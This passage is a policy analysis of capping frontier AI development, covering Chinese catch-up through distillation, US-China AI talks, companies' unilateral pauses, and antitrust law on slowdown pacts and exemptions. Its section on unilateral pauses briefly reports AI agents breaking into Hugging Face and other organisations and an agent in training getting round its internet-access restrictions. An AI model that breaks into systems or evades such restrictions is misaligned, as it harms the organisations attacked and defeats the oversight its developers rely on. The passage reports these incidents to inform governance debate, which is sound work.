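ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the common assumption that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American advances. Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, buy training data after its price has fallen, and use methods that American companies have already shown to work.

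Part of this estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calculates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which on past trends should give them a 13-month lead. Chinese developers recover about half of that lead through distillation. Sixteen is four doublings, so if capability rises evenly with each doubling, halving the computing power that American companies use would shorten the 13-month lead by just over three months.

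Delaying releases might hurt American companies even less. If they kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. There is little evidence on this kind of copying, called distillation, though, and American developers are already making it harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the amount of data copied by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects people to find ways round them. If the safeguards last, Chinese progress will depend less on American models, so an American slowdown will slow it less.

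Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies, and a later fine has no effect on the people using them. If only closed developers accepted a cap, their customers could soon switch to equally good open-weight models, since the best of these were already only months behind. A cap would have to apply before release and cover any developer near the limit, wherever it was. Threatening to withhold computing power might work better on an open-weight developer than threatening its sales, because it may have few sales to lose.

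### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to begin talks that Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and on keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent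 says* (2026).

None of these agreements limits training, chips or capabilities, but an incident channel could prepare the way for a cap. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. In terms of the RAND model, such reports could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

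Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The dispute over chips also makes agreement harder. The new American rule on foreign data centres took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

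### Companies that held back alone

Developers have occasionally slowed down without an agreement, which gives some evidence of the disadvantages of unilateral restraint. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies made their restraint depend on what others were doing, much as the contest models would predict.

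Yet *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that later that year Anthropic kept its Mythos model back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, but no published accounts show how much it gave up.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to Mathur, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. At the recent pace of frontier progress on Epoch AI's index, six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 points, slightly less than the gap between the two best models in September. Anthropic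 may lose less ground than this, since it can keep improving and selling its existing models.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one day's trading and the same essay also called for laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals, and investors may have welcomed those laws.

OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it began a two-week pause in training aimed at deploying its latest models and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It still released GPT-6 Astra in early September and took first place on Epoch AI's index. In late September, it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training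 got round restrictions on its internet access. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI spoke of a real competitive disadvantage but gave no figure.

There is little sign that one company's pause led another to match it. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in August, but it had just disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. No rival is known to have matched its six-week delay. These pauses lasted weeks, except for the four months with Mythos, and the leading American companies are often a few months apart, so a developer could expect to recover. Developers would have to give up much more under a cap that lasted for years, and no frontier developer has tried holding back alone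 for that long.

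## Who can lawfully agree to a cap

An agreement among rival developers to delay their models looks much like a cartel, even though each could delay its own model without breaking competition law. An ordinary cartel restricts output to raise prices. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can keep prices the same and spend less on research. In the contest between four equal rivals, a cap of 5 saved them a total of 55. A judge would want to know how much of such a saving came at customers' expense.

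### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

In the United States, such agreements fall under section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Read literally, section 1 would forbid most business contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", without examining their effects on the market. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can respond that it helps competition, for instance by letting them offer a product that none could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same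 benefit in a less restrictive way.

The choice between these methods may decide a case. Developers that agreed to train nothing above 10²⁵ FLOP would be limiting what they produce, and a court could condemn that outright. The developers would probably reply that courts should condemn outright only familiar kinds of agreement, and that a pact over dangerous AI is new. Holland & Knight expect a court to view joint safety research more favorably than a joint promise to slow down, if the research leaves each company to set its own timetable.

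Safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that Congress had already chosen competition, so defendants may argue that their agreement promotes competition but not that competition itself is harmful. The usual case for a cap on AI is that competition is harmful. Developers could argue instead that customers will buy more AI if they trust it, but that supports common safety tests better than slower progress.

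Companies also compete over the pace of innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the carmakers settled. The carmakers had allegedly delayed a remedy, whereas AI developers who agreed to a cap would be delaying the source of the danger. The public might care a great deal about that difference, but after *Professional Engineers* a court may be unable to consider it.

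### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages (three times their loss). According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they hope to represent paid subscribers nationwide and argue that the slowdown makes subscriptions worth less.

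The plaintiffs rely on what the companies' leaders said in public. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk they were taking.

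Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down but object to a deal that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that rivals may not decide among themselves "that competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for rules, or even for an exemption.

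It is doubtful that the companies agreed to anything definite. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and rivals that merely act alike have not conspired. Stan notes that the complaint cites no internal documents, meeting minutes or confidential witnesses. Amodei suggested several things developers might limit, but Altman's reply, as quoted in Fortune, does not commit OpenAI to any particular limit. The companies' later pauses also show little sign of coordination. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, because several weeks of joint work may have left records the companies would have to hand over.

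The plaintiffs must also show how much better the models would have been without the alleged deal, but even a small loss per subscriber can lead to a large claim. In a hypothetical case where the deal made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 per cent less for six months, each subscriber would have lost $6, and a class of 50 million could claim $900 million after trebling. A court can hold any one defendant liable for the full amount.

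SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to let the company separate its part (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November). This procedural ruling does not settle whether the companies made an unlawful agreement.

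The same four companies and Meta also face a lawsuit for moving too fast. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that nonprofits sued them in a California state court on 12 November to freeze the development of advanced AI. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* says the four nonprofits, which include Public Citizen, rely on the state's unfair competition law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computers. If the nonprofits won, a judge would cap all five companies at once without needing their agreement. But the order would not bind other developers, and the judge would have to define which models it covered.

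### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let developers compare the dangers they have found, but they would need an exemption that also covers promises to one another to stop at a given threshold.

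Competition officials from both parties have reacted coolly. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to the legal news site Mondaq. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law can accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request "a ruse".

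Woodward and Kanter are probably right about rivals that warn each other of a new kind of attack. But a cap requires rivals to agree on how far or how fast to develop AI, and Mondaq considers discussions of training investment, capabilities and release dates much closer to the legal limit.

Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought *Professional Engineers* arguably stops the agencies from weighing safety against competition. If so, courts might reject guidance that approved a slowdown because it was safer, and only Congress could authorise such a slowdown.

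Congress has granted narrow antitrust exemptions before. In 2002 young doctors sued over the national programme that matches applicants to medical residencies, claiming it held down their pay. Two years later Congress declared that taking part in the match was lawful but left agreements to fix pay illegal. It could similarly let AI developers agree to one specific kind of limit while keeping agreements on price illegal. But Congress knew what it was approving because the match had been running for decades, whereas AI developers have not yet settled on a cap that a law could describe so exactly.

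### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that set up a joint research venture. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and members that have notified the government pay only their victims' actual losses instead of three times as much. Developers could therefore run a joint laboratory to study alignment at fairly low antitrust risk. But the Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict members' other research, except to protect the venture's own secrets, so it wouldn't cover a cap on capabilities R&D.

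A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Developers could submit a cap for review, but a favourable letter would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing them, and the department could change its position under new leadership. In July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to run the Antitrust Division, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

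In 2014 the two agencies said jointly that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software. Their statement does not cover prices, output or strategic plans. In 2015 Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law, but excluded information about future competitive planning. On the same reasoning, a developer could probably tell its rivals how a model escaped from a test, but not promise them a date for resuming training.

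Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the nearest thing to a ready-made antitrust waiver. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies in response to a threat to national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to slow an industry down would be unusual. It would also require the president's support, and Tom's Hardware reports that the current president has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

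European Union law is no more permissive. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production, technical development or investment. Companies can defend an agreement if it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

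In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers that agreed to a cap would have a better excuse, since they would aim to prevent harm. But they would still risk European fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, even if they had an American exemption.

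### An accord, a statute or a treaty

Six technology companies have made parallel promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each can monitor its own models and submit to an audit without knowing its rivals' plans, so the accord creates little antitrust risk. But it does not limit compute, capability or speed, and breaking it carries no penalty.

The White House's approval would not be enough to make a cap lawful if the companies added one to the accord. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and accepted it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

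A statute can impose a cap without any agreement between companies. The strictest proposal is Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. An industry draft from October would do nearly the opposite. Common Dreams reports that it would override some state AI laws and narrow the government's power to block models. Amodei's outline of 30 November falls between the two. Besides the thresholds and waiting period, it would require developers to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.

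Amodei has published principles but no bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wants someone to draft a bill based on them, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill. Any federal cap would need the signature of President Trump, who has rejected calls for regulation, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

A treaty could also cover Chinese developers, if China joined and complied. But a treaty binds governments, which then have to bind their own companies. In the United States, that usually takes an act of Congress in addition to the two-thirds Senate vote needed to approve the treaty. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and Congress passed the law applying it to American companies in 1998.

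| | Voluntary accord | Federal statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody in law | Companies under American jurisdiction | Governments, and companies through national law |
| Antitrust risk of a cap | High without an exemption | Low, as companies only obey | Low once national law applies it |
| Penalty for breaking it | Loss of reputation | Whatever Congress sets | National penalties, or action by other members |
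| Who can change it | The signatories | Congress, or an agency it empowers | The member governments |

### Caps that need no agreement between rivals

Developers may campaign together for a government cap, even out of self-interest. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court protected a campaign by railways for laws against the trucking industry. Amodei's plan to set thresholds in law therefore carries much less antitrust risk than OpenAI's proposal that frontier developers commit to common limits themselves.

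A company may also slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its 14-day waiting period. This is lawful because the decision does not depend on anyone else's, but for the same reason the company has no assurance that rivals will follow. Publicly offering to stop if rivals stop too is closer to an agreement, and the FTC has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted.

Developers could share common tests without agreeing to a cap. They could pay an independent body to test every model and publish the results, and each developer would then decide for itself how to respond. A company whose model got a dangerous result might still lose customers or face government intervention. If the developers also promised one another to halt at a certain score, that agreement would be a cap, and they would need an antitrust exemption. They would not need one if a government required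 them to halt at that score.

Shared monitoring needs similar care. Detailed figures on each rival's compute would help developers enforce a cap, but they would also help a cartel catch members who cheat. The regular disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would be legally safer if a law required them. Evaluators who work inside several companies would have to avoid passing one company's release plans to another.
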